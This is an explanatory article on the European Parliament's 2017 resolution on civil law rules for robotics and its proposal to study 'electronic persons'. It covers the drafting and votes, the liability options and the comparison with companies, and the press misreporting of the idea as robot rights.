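# The European Parliament's 2017 proposal to consider "electronic persons"

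## What paragraph 59(f) says and how it was drafted

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament, the elected chamber of the European Union, adopted a resolution titled *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Civil law governs dealings between private parties, including who pays for damage. The resolution has 68 paragraphs and an annex, and covers topics including drones, care robots, surgery, jobs and data protection. In paragraph 59 Parliament called on the European Commission, the EU's executive, to study six ways of paying for the damage that robots cause. The last of these, item (f), is the resolution's best-known passage. It would create a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would themselves be responsible for compensating for the damage they cause.

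In law, a person is anything with legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties, for example to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings have it as natural persons, and companies have it as legal persons because the law gives it to them. Supporters of paragraph 59(f) took the company as their model, as the EU-funded RoboLaw project had done before them. A robot has no legal personality. It is a thing that somebody owns, and if it breaks a window, a human being or a company has to pay for the damage, whereas an electronic person would be liable itself.

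### A request that the Commission could refuse

As a rule, only the Commission can propose EU legislation, which Parliament then amends and votes on. However, Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows Parliament, by a majority of all its members, to ask the Commission to submit a proposal. The Commission may decline but must give its reasons. A resolution under Article 225 therefore does not change anyone's rights, and courts cannot apply it as law.

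Paragraph 59(f) carries even less weight than that. In paragraph 65, Parliament formally requested a directive (an EU law that member states carry over into their own) along the lines of the recommendations in the annex. Paragraph 59 concerns an earlier stage, the Commission's assessment of the directive's likely impact. Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions" during that assessment, and listed six items after the words "such as". The Commission could have done everything paragraph 59(f) asked by examining electronic personality and rejecting it.

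### From the working group to the plenary vote

In January 2015 Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group on legal questions about robotics and artificial intelligence. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg Socialist, became rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report. Her text, the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), is dated 31 May 2016. Six other committees gave opinions, and Parltrack, a website that archives parliamentary procedures, counts 926 amendments on the whole file. That year the committee also had a study from Parliament's own policy department that rejected legal personality for robots. European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence* records that the committee approved the report on 12 January 2017. The vote was 17 to 2 with 2 abstentions,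 according to a news item on MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* page.

Parliament's own pages give two different results for the plenary vote. Its press release gave 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. The summary in its Legislative Observatory, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, has 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack repeats that figure. The Polish edition of the minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), confirms the press release's figure, which Agence Europe also reported in *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. The other figure is two lines higher in the minutes' table of results, for a vote on whether to keep the word "strictly" in recital AD, and seems to have been copied into the summary by mistake. A request under Article 225 needed 376 votes, a majority of the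 751 seats, so the resolution passed with 20 votes to spare, not 75.

Delvaux was still disappointed, because the plenary had voted by 328 to 286 to delete a passage on a possible basic income. Agence Europe quotes a tweet in which she blamed a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate".

### The gap in the existing rules

Parliament gave its reasons for acting on robots and liability in recitals AB to AI, which are among the "whereas" clauses. Its argument depends on the difference between fault-based and strict liability. Under fault-based rules a victim has to show that somebody behaved carelessly, while under strict liability it is enough to prove the damage and its cause. The Product Liability Directive of 1985 made producers strictly liable, but only for defective products, so the victim has to prove the defect as well.

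In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot leaves the factory in good working order. Over some months on the pavement, it learns to save time by cutting across a cycle lane, and one morning it knocks a cyclist down. Who has to compensate the cyclist?

The European Parliament started from the premise in recital AB that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it can be treated as a simple tool of its maker, operator, owner or user. In recital AC, it asked whether robots fit the existing legal categories or need a new one. Recital AD states that a robot cannot itself be liable under existing law, and that a human is liable only if the harm can be traced to that person and they could have foreseen and avoided it. Our cyclist already has a problem under these rules, because the owner was not careless and the programmer had no reason to expect the habit. Parliament accepted in recital AE that the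 rules on defective products and on harmful use do apply to robots, but concluded in recital AF that these traditional rules will not determine who has to pay when a robot makes its own decisions.

Recital AH says the Product Liability Directive covers only manufacturing defects, and only when the injured person can prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Someone injured by a machine that worked as built would still have to find a defect in it. Recital AI adds that the legal framework falls short for the new generation of robots in any case, because robots that learn from their own experience will behave in ways nobody can foresee. Recital AG says the ordinary rules of contract also do not apply to machines that can choose a counterparty, negotiate terms and conclude a deal.

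The reasoning between recitals AD and AF is weak. Recital AD ends with a concession that manufacturers, operators, owners or users "could be held strictly liable" for what a robot does. That concession depends on the word "strictly", which 138 members voted to remove. A strictly liable owner pays whether or not anyone could have foreseen the accident, and the owner of a delivery robot is not hard to find. If a legislature makes any one of those four parties strictly liable, the cyclist has somebody to sue. The recitals therefore make a fair case that fault-based rules and the 1985 directive leave some victims without a remedy, but they do not show that only a new kind of person could provide one.

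Recital AF, which states that traditional liability rules would not suffice for robots that can make autonomous decisions, passed by 547 votes to 45. The half of recital AC that raises the possibility of a new legal category passed by 433 to 170.

### Six options to study

Paragraph 59 lists these possibilities for the Commission to examine:

- (a) Producers or owners of certain categories of robot would have to buy insurance, as car owners do.
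- (b) A compensation fund, meaning money that contributors set aside in advance, would "not only" pay where no insurance covers the damage. (The English sentence stops there and never gets to the second purpose.)
- (c) A manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into such a fund, or joined the others in taking out insurance, would enjoy limited liability, a cap on what a victim could claim from them.
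- (d) The EU would choose between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot, and between a single fee when a robot goes on sale and regular contributions over its lifetime.
- (e) Each robot would have a number in an EU register, where anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the contributors, and the limits of the fund's liability for damage to property.
- (f) In the long run, the most sophisticated robots at least could become electronic persons.

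Paragraph 59 does not make its options mutually exclusive. Items (a) to (e) leave liability with humans and companies, but together they would already give a robot much of what a debtor needs: an entry in a register, money to cover claims and a published limit on liability. Item (f) would make the robot itself the debtor.

The neighbouring paragraphs restrict all six options. In paragraph 53, Parliament left the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which puts liability on whoever was able to reduce the risk and deal with its effects, even if they had not been careless. Under paragraph 52, which matters more for item (f), whatever solution the EU chose should not limit the damages a victim could recover merely because a non-human agent had caused the harm, except where the damage was to property. A robot's fund could therefore have capped a claim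 for a dented car, but not an injured cyclist's claim.

### How the wording changed

Delvaux's draft already included the electronic person, in stronger terms. In the wording that MacSurfer reproduces, the draft would have made the most sophisticated robots electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations", an open-ended set that included compensating anyone they harmed. The final text makes the electronic person "responsible for making good any damage" and mentions no rights alongside that duty. The duty still implies some capacity to hold rights, since a robot that has to pay must be able to have money and a victim must be able to claim against it, but the final text no longer leaves the set of rights and duties open.

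The final text also added two qualifications. It proposes the status only for "the long run", whereas in paragraph 51 Parliament wanted legislation for developments it could foresee within 10 to 15 years. It also adds "possibly" to the second half of the item, which would extend electronic personality to robots that make autonomous decisions or otherwise deal independently with third parties. That half goes well beyond accidents and would cover the contract-making machines in recital AG. The final text kept the loose phrase "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots", which sets a minimum but no maximum.

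The committee must have made these changes, because the plenary minutes list only amendments to delete item (f), and none to reword it. Members therefore voted on the softer version on 12 January 2017, though the MacSurfer news item about that vote still quoted the draft's "specific rights and obligations".

A second change, in what became paragraph 56, matters about as much. Delvaux's draft would have lowered other parties' responsibility as a robot's autonomy grew. Combined with the proposal for electronic persons with duties of their own, this would have shifted liability from people to robots as the robots became more capable. The final paragraph reverses this. The greater a robot's autonomy or capacity to learn, and the longer its training, "the greater the responsibility of its trainer should be". Parliament complicated this rule by warning against confusing the skills a robot gets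 from training with those it teaches itself, but closed the paragraph by noting that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

The liberal group, ALDE, asked for a separate vote on those six words, and the plenary kept them. Without them, Parliament would have permanently ruled out holding a robot responsible in paragraph 56, then asked the Commission to consider it in paragraph 59.

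### The vote on item (f)

Members also voted on item (f) by itself. A group of at least 38 of them and the Eurosceptic EFDD group had tabled identical amendments to strike it out. The European Parliament minutes give the result as 285 for deletion, 313 against and 20 abstentions. Had fifteen opponents of deletion changed sides, electronic persons would have vanished from the resolution. Counting the names in the roll call gives this breakdown:

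| Political group | For deletion | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (Christian Democrats) | 65 | 103 | 13 |
| S&D (Socialists) | 24 | 140 | 0 |
| ECR (Conservatives) | 52 | 2 | 3 |
| ALDE (Liberals) | 51 | 10 | 2 |
| GUE/NGL (Left) | 3 | 38 | 2 |
| Greens/EFA | 43 | 2 | 0 |
| EFDD (Eurosceptics) | 6 | 13 | 0 |
| ENF (far right) | 31 | 4 | 0 |
| No group | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Both sides of the vote included parties of the left and right. The Greens voted with the Conservatives and the far right to delete item (f), and the Christian Democrats supplied a third of the votes that kept it. According to Parltrack's breakdown by country, thirteen EFDD members, all Italian, voted against their own group's amendment, and 17 of the 21 Italian Socialists who took part broke with their group. Parliament agreed almost unanimously that the law had a gap, with 547 votes for recital AF, but split almost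 evenly on whether the Commission should even consider this way of filling it. The committee's list had also included an item (g), which the plenary voted out.

### What the annex leaves out

In paragraph 65, Parliament formally requested a directive that followed the annex, so the annex is the best guide to what it wanted in the law. On liability, Parliament recommended in the annex that the EU establish a compulsory insurance scheme, which could require producers to insure the robots they make, and a supplementary fund for damage that no insurance covers. It repeated the rule that the law should not restrict damages for harm other than property damage, and again left the Commission to choose between strict liability and risk management. Parliament therefore recommended that the directive include insurance and a fund, which paragraph 59 lists as options to explore.

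The annex does not mention electronic personality. The closest passage is in a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers, but it states that such a code "should consider humans, not robots, as the responsible agents".

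## The case for: a robot that pays damages as a company does

Because a company is a legal person, its assets and debts belong to it and not to its shareholders. Most companies also have limited liability, so shareholders can lose only what they put in. If a courier company's van crushes a parked car, the car's owner claims against the company, and the shareholders keep their homes even if the company cannot pay.

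Lawyers developed this arrangement because it was useful, and it did not require anyone to believe that an institution could think. *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (Pizzetti, 2025) traces it to the medieval church, whose lawyers began to separate an abbey or a diocese from the abbot or bishop running it. Commercial law used the same idea to let investors share a company's profits without being ruined by its bankruptcy. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, relied on this precedent in an interview for *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’* (Delcker, 2018). She wanted the EU to give robots some sort of legal personality "like companies have".

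An electronic person would have all three features. A fund would give it assets, item (f) of paragraph 59 would make it a debtor, and item (c) would limit the liability of the people behind it. This could help the cyclist whom the delivery robot knocked down. The cyclist would not have to work out whether the manufacturer, the programmer, the owner or the trainer was to blame, which could take years and several expert witnesses. The fund would already hold the money, even if the owner had since gone bankrupt.

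The contributors would also gain, because they would know in advance the most they could lose over damaged property. According to the RoboLaw project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, heavy liability can make robots safer and more acceptable to the public, but can also scare off manufacturers and users and delay useful machines.

### From registration to payment

The items in paragraph 59 suggest a procedure, though Parliament never set one out. It would begin with an entry in the EU register, which a new European agency for robotics might run.

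Under Delvaux's draft, the manufacturer, programmer, owner and user could all pay into the fund in varying proportions. Besides compensating victims, the fund was to handle "various financial operations in the interests of the robot", such as investments, donations and payments for the robot's services. This second purpose, which is missing from item (b) of the final text, would have made the fund work like a company's bank account, growing as the robot earned, rather than like a deposit. Supporters kept the idea of a robot with an income, though, and Delcker reports a proposal for compulsory insurance paid for partly from the robot's accumulated wealth.

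After an accident, the victim would look up the robot's number and bring a claim against it. The draft would have made strict liability the rule, but the final text left that choice to the Commission. Somebody would also have to represent the robot in court. CORDIS lists this among the problems a legislature would have to solve, and the resolution does not address it. A statute could appoint the fund's manager to do this, much as directors act for a company.

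If the victim won, the fund would pay. Paragraph 59 has no rule for a fund that runs out. The contributors might have to top it up, the robot might go through some kind of insolvency, or the victim might bear the rest of the loss.

### What the experts had proposed

Delvaux later described a narrower use for electronic personality. In a 2018 interview with Leaders League, *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)*, she discussed accidents in which the robot is so autonomous that no one is liable. She said several experts had proposed using electronic personality to raise a fund for the victims, and named Andrea Bertolini, a private-law scholar at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, and Alain Bensoussan, a Paris technology lawyer. This is the most attractive version of the proposal, because the fund would pay only where the victim had nobody else to claim from, so no victim would lose a defendant.

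Bertolini's own writings are more cautious, and his reasons partly differ. He set out the idea in a passage on personal care robots in *Regulating Robotics*, a paper published by the European Parliament (2014). He expected such robots to be used in so many situations that some of their effects would be unforeseeable. The Product Liability Directive exempts a producer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when the product went on sale, so this defence might often succeed. Users would also struggle to prove that the robot had malfunctioned. So far, this is close to the accident Delvaux had in mind.

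Bertolini proposed treating the robot as a separate entity with its own capital, from which it would meet its obligations and pay for damage. He compared this to the policy choice that legislatures made for corporations, and said its purpose was "shielding the humans behind the robot". Whoever supplied the capital would ultimately bear the cost. If the robot charged for its services, the owner could take part of the fee as a dividend and leave the rest to cover damages. People could buy and sell shares in the robot, and the law could authorise it to carry out particular transactions, such as a sale. Bertolini conceded that insurance could achieve some of the same results.

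The RoboLaw guidelines of 2014 were just as selective, recommending different rules for driverless vehicles, prostheses, surgical robots and robot companions. Bertolini's summary on Robohub, *RoboLaw* (2014), mentions legal personality only for robot companions, as one solution among others. For driverless vehicles, he thought compulsory insurance for owners might be enough. He wrote that a robot's ability to act autonomously, or even to learn, is not in itself a reason to change its legal treatment. He thought the decision should depend on how existing rules would affect a particular kind of machine and whether that effect was desirable.

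Parliament adopted the tool but not this way of deciding when to use it. Item (f) picks out robots by how sophisticated they are and whether they make autonomous decisions, qualities Bertolini considered insufficient.

Delvaux heard about RoboLaw at a workshop in autumn 2014, and told the robot-law scholar Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, that the project's results "laid the cornerstone of our work". Her draft's recital on existing liability law follows the project's summary almost word for word, but where the researchers had introduced the possibility of strict liability with "More importantly, though", Delvaux's version has "in addition". The change made the most promising way of closing the gap seem secondary.

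Bertolini defended item (f) after the vote. In Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* (2017), he described electronic personhood as "purely functional", a tool for registering, insuring and managing some devices, especially AI without a body. But he also called the attribution of personhood "a possible non-issue", and showed more interest in holding liable the one party best able to reduce the cost of accidents and buy insurance. *Artificial Intelligence and civil liability* (Bertolini, 2020) developed this into a system of strict liability with a "single entry point for litigation". A later study for Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator.

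A single responsible operator gives the cyclist most of the benefits expected from electronic personality. The cyclist has one obvious defendant and does not need to investigate who trained the robot or wrote its code. In 2018, Delvaux also favoured the risk-management approach. If that approach always makes someone liable, Delvaux's victims' fund will rarely have to pay.

### A worked example

In this invented case, a robot with a fund of €100,000 hits a pedestrian and then crashes through a shop. The pedestrian's injuries come to €300,000 and the damage to the shop to €150,000, for a total loss of €450,000.

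If the robot is the only debtor, they share its €100,000 in proportion to their losses. The pedestrian gets €66,667 and the shopkeeper €33,333, about 22 cents for every euro lost. Paragraph 52 would protect the pedestrian's right to the full €300,000, but that right is of little use against a debtor with €100,000.

The cap in Delvaux's draft would limit the shopkeeper's claim to the amount in the fund but would not apply to the pedestrian's. The pedestrian could recover the full €300,000 from a liable manufacturer, programmer, owner or user, if that defendant could pay. If the whole fund went to the shopkeeper, the victims would receive €400,000 in total. But the draft does not establish who would be paid first from the fund. If the pedestrian emptied it and collected the other €200,000 from the human defendant, the shopkeeper would get nothing.

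With compulsory insurance, the result depends on the policy. An insurer that covered the robot for €1 million would pay both victims in full.

| Who pays | Pedestrian (lost €300,000) | Shopkeeper (lost €150,000) | Total recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's fund alone | €66,667 | €33,333 | €100,000 |
| Fund plus a solvent human defendant, under the draft's cap | €300,000 | €0 to €100,000 | €300,000 to €400,000 |
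| Insurer, with cover of €1 million | €300,000 | €150,000 | €450,000 |

The last row assumes a generous policy, but Parliament did not propose a minimum. If the policy covered only €100,000 and there were no other defendant, the victims would be in the same position as in the first row. Oxford Martin School's *Law-abiding robots?* says that Parliament's scheme "might work" but "foists off much of the responsibility" to insurers. Car crashes mostly happen independently of one another, but one bad software update could send thousands of robots through shop windows in the same week, leaving insurers with all the claims at once.

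Electronic personality does not change the last row. The insurer pays €450,000 whether the policy is in the name of the robot or its owner, as long as it covers the accident. How much the victims get depends on how much money there is and how many debtors they can pursue.

### Does the robot replace the human defendants or join them?

The first two rows of the table differ greatly because in the second a human or a company is still liable alongside the robot. The resolution does not settle whether anyone else would be liable. Item (f) makes electronic persons responsible for "any damage they may cause", but does not say that they alone are responsible. Item (c) suggests that the humans would remain liable, since capping a manufacturer's liability would be pointless if it had none. However, a recital in Delvaux's draft called for rules on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible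 for its acts, which would allow for cases where no one else is responsible.

Delvaux's own explanations do not agree either. In 2016 she asked Weng whether an owner should still be liable for damage caused by a smart robot, and offered electronic personality as a possible way forward, after rules for self-driving cars and drones. She asks the same question and gives the same answer in the undated article *Standardising the Rights of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*. This sounds as if the robot would be liable instead of the owner. But by 2018 she was describing a fund for cases where no one was liable, and according to Delcker she stressed that a robot would remain a machine "with a human backing it".

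This choice is the most important detail of the scheme, and the objection that manufacturers would escape liability depends on it. The proposal is easiest to defend if victims can claim damages from the robot as well as from everyone who would otherwise be liable.

### How far the comparison with companies goes

If a company keeps paying damages, its directors may lose their jobs and its shareholders their dividends, so someone with the power to make it more careful has a reason to. Losing its fund would not deter a robot, so the incentive has to work through the fund's contributors. If their liability is limited to the fund, they have little reason to spend more on safety than the fund is worth.

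A company's founders give it capital because they want it to trade, and it can borrow or issue shares if it needs more. A robot would have only what people gave it, plus any earnings it was legally allowed to keep. Those contributors would have good reason to give as little as possible, so any workable scheme would need a legal minimum. An electronic person therefore looks more like a subsidiary with one machine and a small bank balance than like a large company. An owner could already create such a subsidiary by putting a robot into a company of its own.

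Limited liability affects creditors differently even when the debtor is an ordinary company. Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, notes that a bank can renegotiate the risk with the company it lends to, while the victims of pollution from a mine cannot. Robots would create the same division. A wholesaler who sells to a shopping robot can check the register first and refuse the deal if the fund is too small, but a cyclist hit by a robot learns the size of its fund only after the crash.

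Supporters answer that when people abuse a company's separate personality, courts can sometimes disregard it and reach the people behind it, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Avila Negri reports that one enthusiast for robot personality thought this remedy would deal with programmers and engineers trying to avoid responsibility. Avila Negri rejects the argument because the remedy still treats every company, and by extension every robot, as the same kind of abstract person. He would rather have different liability rules for different uses of robots and different types of damage. He also objects that the law can set money aside for victims without creating a new person to own it. This second objection is harder to answer, and Bertolini's concession about insurance supports it.

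### Personality made to measure

The supporters' best reply is that an electronic person need not have all the rights and duties of a company, because a legislature can grant some and withhold the rest. Roman law did this with slaves. It generally treated them as things, Pizzetti explains, but let them testify in court in certain cases and spend a limited sum of their own, called the *peculium*. A modern statute could limit an electronic person to holding a fund and paying damages from it. It could also set a minimum for the fund, appoint a representative, and keep the manufacturer liable for any damages the fund did not cover.

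The comparison with companies shows that a robot can be a legal person, since a legislature could make it one. It is less convincing as an argument for using that status to compensate accident victims. Most of the fixes to the scheme require a human or a company to pay after all, and if the manufacturer has to cover any shortfall, the cyclist might as well sue the manufacturer.

The case for limited personality is stronger in contracts, which the second half of item (f) was meant to cover. Pizzetti proposes a status called "legal agentivity" for the most advanced systems, somewhere between a person and a thing. The law would recognise that these systems can act in legal transactions, but they would remain products, and personhood and the dignity attached to it would stay with human beings. A wholesaler who receives an order from a shopping robot needs to know who is bound by it and what money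 backs it, and can ask before delivering the goods. A register entry and a published fund would provide this information.

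## Whether it was a proposal for robot rights: the press reports and Delvaux's corrections

An electronic person would have owed compensation for damage it caused, paid from a fund. But many readers first learned of the idea from reports that the EU planned to give robots rights, or even human rights. Some reporters described a request to study an option as a plan or a law. Others presented a committee vote as an EU decision, or confused liability for damage with rights.

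### From "specific rights" to "human rights" in six days

Reuters covered Delvaux's draft on 21 June 2016, in a story that Fortune ran as *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as ‘Electronic Persons’ in Europe* (2016). Reuters opened by warning that robot workers could become electronic persons, with their owners liable for the robots' social security, if the EU adopted "a draft plan". But in the draft, electronic personality was only an option for the Commission to study. Delvaux also wanted companies to disclose how much they saved in social security contributions by using robots instead of staff. Governments might one day have used these figures to justify a charge on robot owners, but the draft did not include one.

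Reuters was more careful further down its article. It quoted the main clause of item (f) word for word, including the phrase "specific rights and obligations", but explained only in the last paragraph that the resolution would not be binding even if it passed. Before that, it reported the views of Patrick Schwarzkopf of VDMA, a German engineering association, who thought electronic persons might arrive in 50 years but not in 10, and worried that the scheme would stunt robotics.

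On 27 June the law firm Bristows summarised the story for its clients in *Robots will become ‘electronic persons’ under European Union plan* (2016). The firm wrote that the EU was considering "giving robots human rights" and named Reuters as its source, but the Reuters story in Fortune does not mention human rights. Bristows also changed "could" to "will" in the title and replaced social security with taxes that owners would pay on their robots' behalf.

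The "specific rights" in the draft would have been whichever rights a statute listed, unlike human rights, which people have without a legislature choosing each one.

### A committee becomes the EU

When the Legal Affairs Committee approved the report on 12 January 2017, the news agency AFP ran the headline *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017). The Irish news site TheJournal.ie reused the story under its own headline, which attributed the call for kill switches and "electronic persons" to the EU. At that point, seventeen members of one committee had voted for the report. The full Parliament would not vote for another five weeks, and the Commission had proposed nothing.

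The article mentioned the committee and the coming plenary vote. But it was wrong to say that the resolution, once passed, could "force" the Commission to begin work on laws, because the Commission can decline. The kill switches came from a model licence for designers, a list of recommendations that each begin "You should".

TheJournal.ie also quoted the "specific rights and obligations" that the committee had just removed. This was understandable, because the adopted text was not yet public, as Out-Law, a legal news service run by the firm Pinsent Masons, noted after the vote. Out-Law itself quoted the 2016 draft because Parliament's statement suggested that the adopted text would be broadly similar.

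The press had less excuse for leaving out Delvaux's explanation, because the European Parliament (2017) published an interview with her on the day of the vote. The interview also appeared as EU Reporter's *Rise of the #robots*. In it she compared a limited "e-personality" to the status of companies, "at least where compensation is concerned". TheJournal.ie's article repeats word for word her remark in the interview that robots might appear to show empathy but cannot feel it, yet it omits her answer about electronic personality.

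Other reporters printed the explanation and still got the story wrong. Future Timeline's *EU considers “electronic personhood” for robots* (2017), dated 24 January, opens by reporting that the committee had voted to create a robot "bill of rights", though it later reproduces Delvaux's comparison with companies. VICE understood that the committee was concerned with legal responsibility, but thought its purpose was to provide a framework for "exercising retribution" against robots that hurt people. Civil liability is mainly about compensating the victim, so a robot's fund would have paid the cyclist's hospital bills without anyone punishing the robot.

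Some journalists read the proposal correctly that month. BBC News's *MEPs vote on robots’ legal status*, in the summary reposted by Kirkpatrick (2017), reported that the committee's text "looks at whether" to give robots legal status. The title of The Verge's *Giving robots 'personhood' is actually about making corporations accountable* (2017) emphasizes liability, although critics of electronic personality feared it would make corporations less accountable.

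Even accurate coverage of item (f) left out most of the report. In *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (Robohub, 2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield called it "a great shame" that most headlines were about personhood. He thought the proposed code of ethical conduct was the most important recommendation.

### Why the confusion was easy

Delvaux's draft begins with references to Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague. A few recitals later, it states that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics must be regarded as directed at designers, producers and operators until robots become self-aware, "if ever". Anders Sandberg, writing for the Oxford Martin School in July 2016, found the draft "far more sedate" than the news reports about it, but thought the references to Asimov and self-awareness were a blunder that invited "strange journalistic readings". The final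 resolution removed the reference to self-aware robots but kept those to Asimov and Frankenstein.

Recital T of the draft gave reporters a better excuse. In it, Delvaux asked whether robots should be regarded as "natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects", or whether they needed a new category with its own rights and duties. She was probably just listing the existing categories, but anyone who claimed that Parliament was considering whether to treat robots like people could have cited this sentence. The final text does not include the list.

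The word "person" also invited misreading, because lawyers use it for anything that can owe money, while most other people use it only for human beings. In IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry*, Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, said that putting the word in a draft probably meant trouble. The article itself is an example. It reported Delvaux's comparison with companies correctly, but its subtitle announced "rights for 'smart' robots", and it went on to discuss whether engineers should build robots that would mind being owned.

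Delvaux's own remarks did not always help to correct the press reports. TheJournal.ie quotes her as warning, in an interview with the website EurActiv, of an "apocalyptic scenario where robots turn on their human masters", which was more likely to make headlines than insurance.

Members of Parliament misread the proposal too, and they had the final wording of item (f) in front of them. The verbatim record of the debate on 15 February 2017, the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017), shows several of them treating it as a grant of rights:

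- Arne Gericke, a German member of the Conservative group, compared the report to a cheap novel and called legal personality for robots a "bioethical no-go". He read out item (f) as an instruction to create the status, leaving out that the Commission was only to study it.
- Joëlle Mélin, of the French far right, predicted that legal personality would soon give machines greater rights than fallible humans.
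- Marijana Petir, a Croatian Christian Democrat who had tabled amendments, urged colleagues to vote against the status and so make clear that robots do not have equal rights with people.

Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Socialist, reminded Gericke that many kinds of company have legal personality, and asked whether he had actually read the report. Gericke replied that he wanted to stop a car from becoming a legal person whose manufacturer could no longer be held liable. This objection is much better than his first, and does not depend on robots having human rights. José Bové, a French Green, argued that the law of persons had until then covered only humans and groups of humans, so the choice of words was itself dangerous.

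The roll call does not show how many of the 285 members who voted to delete item (f) feared robot rights and how many were worried about manufacturers. But it does mean the press was not solely responsible for the misunderstanding.

### Sophia and the vacuum cleaner

In October 2017, eight months after the resolution, Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot built by the Hong Kong firm Hanson Robotics. According to Cato Unbound, the award followed a public interview at the country's Future Investment Initiative, in which one of the robot's lines was that fears of an AI takeover were unfounded. The award had nothing to do with compensating accident victims. Citizenship is a bond between a state and a human being, and Parliament had not suggested it for robots.

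Later stories about electronic persons still featured Sophia. Delcker's April 2018 article, otherwise careful about the comparison with companies, has a section on the robot's citizenship, its United Nations title and its appearance at the Munich Security Conference. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who had signed that month's open letter against electronic personality, told Delcker that such performances were "very dangerous" for lawmakers, who are not engineers and tend to believe what they see. Sophia had been appearing in public since March 2016, so some members may have seen it before they voted, but the citizenship came too late to influence the resolution.

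*Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, Cuddy's Euronews report of 13 April 2018 on the open letter, repeated two earlier errors. The headline referred to legal personality as "robot rights", and the first sentence had experts warning the Commission about "plans to grant robots legal status", though the Commission had only a request to study the idea. Cuddy also quoted a passage on the coming industrial revolution as part of the resolution, but the quotation ends with the need to consider "all its implications", which is the wording of the 2016 draft. Parliament changed this in the final text to "legal and ethical implications and effects, without stifling innovation". The adopted resolution had been public for over a year when the article appeared, so Cuddy did not have Out-Law's excuse.

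Twelve days later the Commission presented its strategy for artificial intelligence. At the press conference somebody asked Andrus Ansip, the vice-president responsible for the digital single market, whether robots would take over in Brussels and have human rights. Ansip said that a robot was cleaning his apartment as he spoke, and added, "I don't think my vacuum cleaner has to get human rights" (Embling, *I won't be replaced by robot vacuum cleaner, quips EU commissioner*).

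Ansip's joke was about a proposal that Parliament had not made. Item (f) concerned liability and referred to the most sophisticated robots, which do not include vacuum cleaners. The questioner, not Ansip, had brought up human rights. Delvaux had also mentioned a vacuum cleaner in her Leaders League interview the week before, but to make a more serious point. She asked how one legal definition could cover a vacuum cleaner, a self-driving car and an algorithm.

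### Delvaux's corrections

Delvaux had described electronic personality as a distant option from the start. In July 2016 she told Weng that it "could be an option later, in a second step". In the interview of 12 January 2017 she said it was "not for tomorrow", and that the immediate need was a legal framework for robots already on sale or likely to arrive within 10 to 15 years.

She became more direct as the vote approached. When Facebook users asked her about robots' legal rights and other topics, she replied that the legislation was meant to improve life for humans, "not robots", according to L24's *Seminar on robotics* (2017). She opened the plenary debate on 15 February by saying that robots are not human and that there was no question of treating them as such. She closed it by describing the report as an attempt to start a debate.

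In April 2018 Delvaux again had to explain, this time to Delcker, that the idea was not about human rights. She said her main aim had been to start a public debate. She was "more and more convinced" that existing law could not deal with self-learning machines, but was not sure that electronic personality was the answer. She said Parliament might conclude "that it is not a good idea".

On 13 April Delvaux answered the open letter in a press release. According to Hansens's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she complained that the signatories had read only part of her report, which surprised her because some of them had apparently contributed to the work behind it. She repeated that Parliament had asked for a study and had never intended to give robots human rights. Hansens's English text muddles this correction by stating that Parliament had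 asked the Commission to analyse the consequences of "such rights", which, taken literally, means that Parliament wanted a study of human rights for robots.

Delvaux also said that she personally preferred the risk-management approach, and six days later she called it her "favorite option" in the Leaders League interview. She had described the report's purpose the same way to the plenary 14 months earlier, so her account of it does not appear to be a retreat under criticism. Her position on risk management, however, seems to have changed. Her 2016 draft made strict liability the rule, and in January 2017 she presented the two approaches as alternatives without choosing between them.

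Delvaux's definitions of the two approaches to liability also changed. In January 2017 she said strict liability should fall on the manufacturer, as the party "best placed to limit the damage", while risk management meant testing for risks beforehand and sharing the compensation among everyone involved. By April 2018 she was describing risk management as making the best-placed person liable.

### Which rights an electronic person would have

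Parliament asked the Commission to study a status that would have given some robots a few legal rights, because legal personality always includes some rights. Neither the draft nor the final resolution proposed human rights for robots.

Legal personality is also separate from moral personhood, as the legal philosopher John Danaher explains on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2017). Legal systems have given legal personality to companies and rivers, which are not usually considered moral persons, and denied it to women and slaves, who were moral persons.

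An electronic person that only had to compensate accident victims would need little more than a right to its fund and someone to defend it in court. If it also made contracts, it would need to be able to enforce them. For example, a shopping robot that owes a wholesaler €500 for a delivery should have some remedy if the boxes arrive empty. None of this involves a right to life, to vote or to refuse to be switched off. The European Parliament moved further away from such rights in the final resolution. It included the "absence of life in the biological sense" in its suggested definition of a smart robot and called it essential that humans keep control of intelligent machines "at all times".

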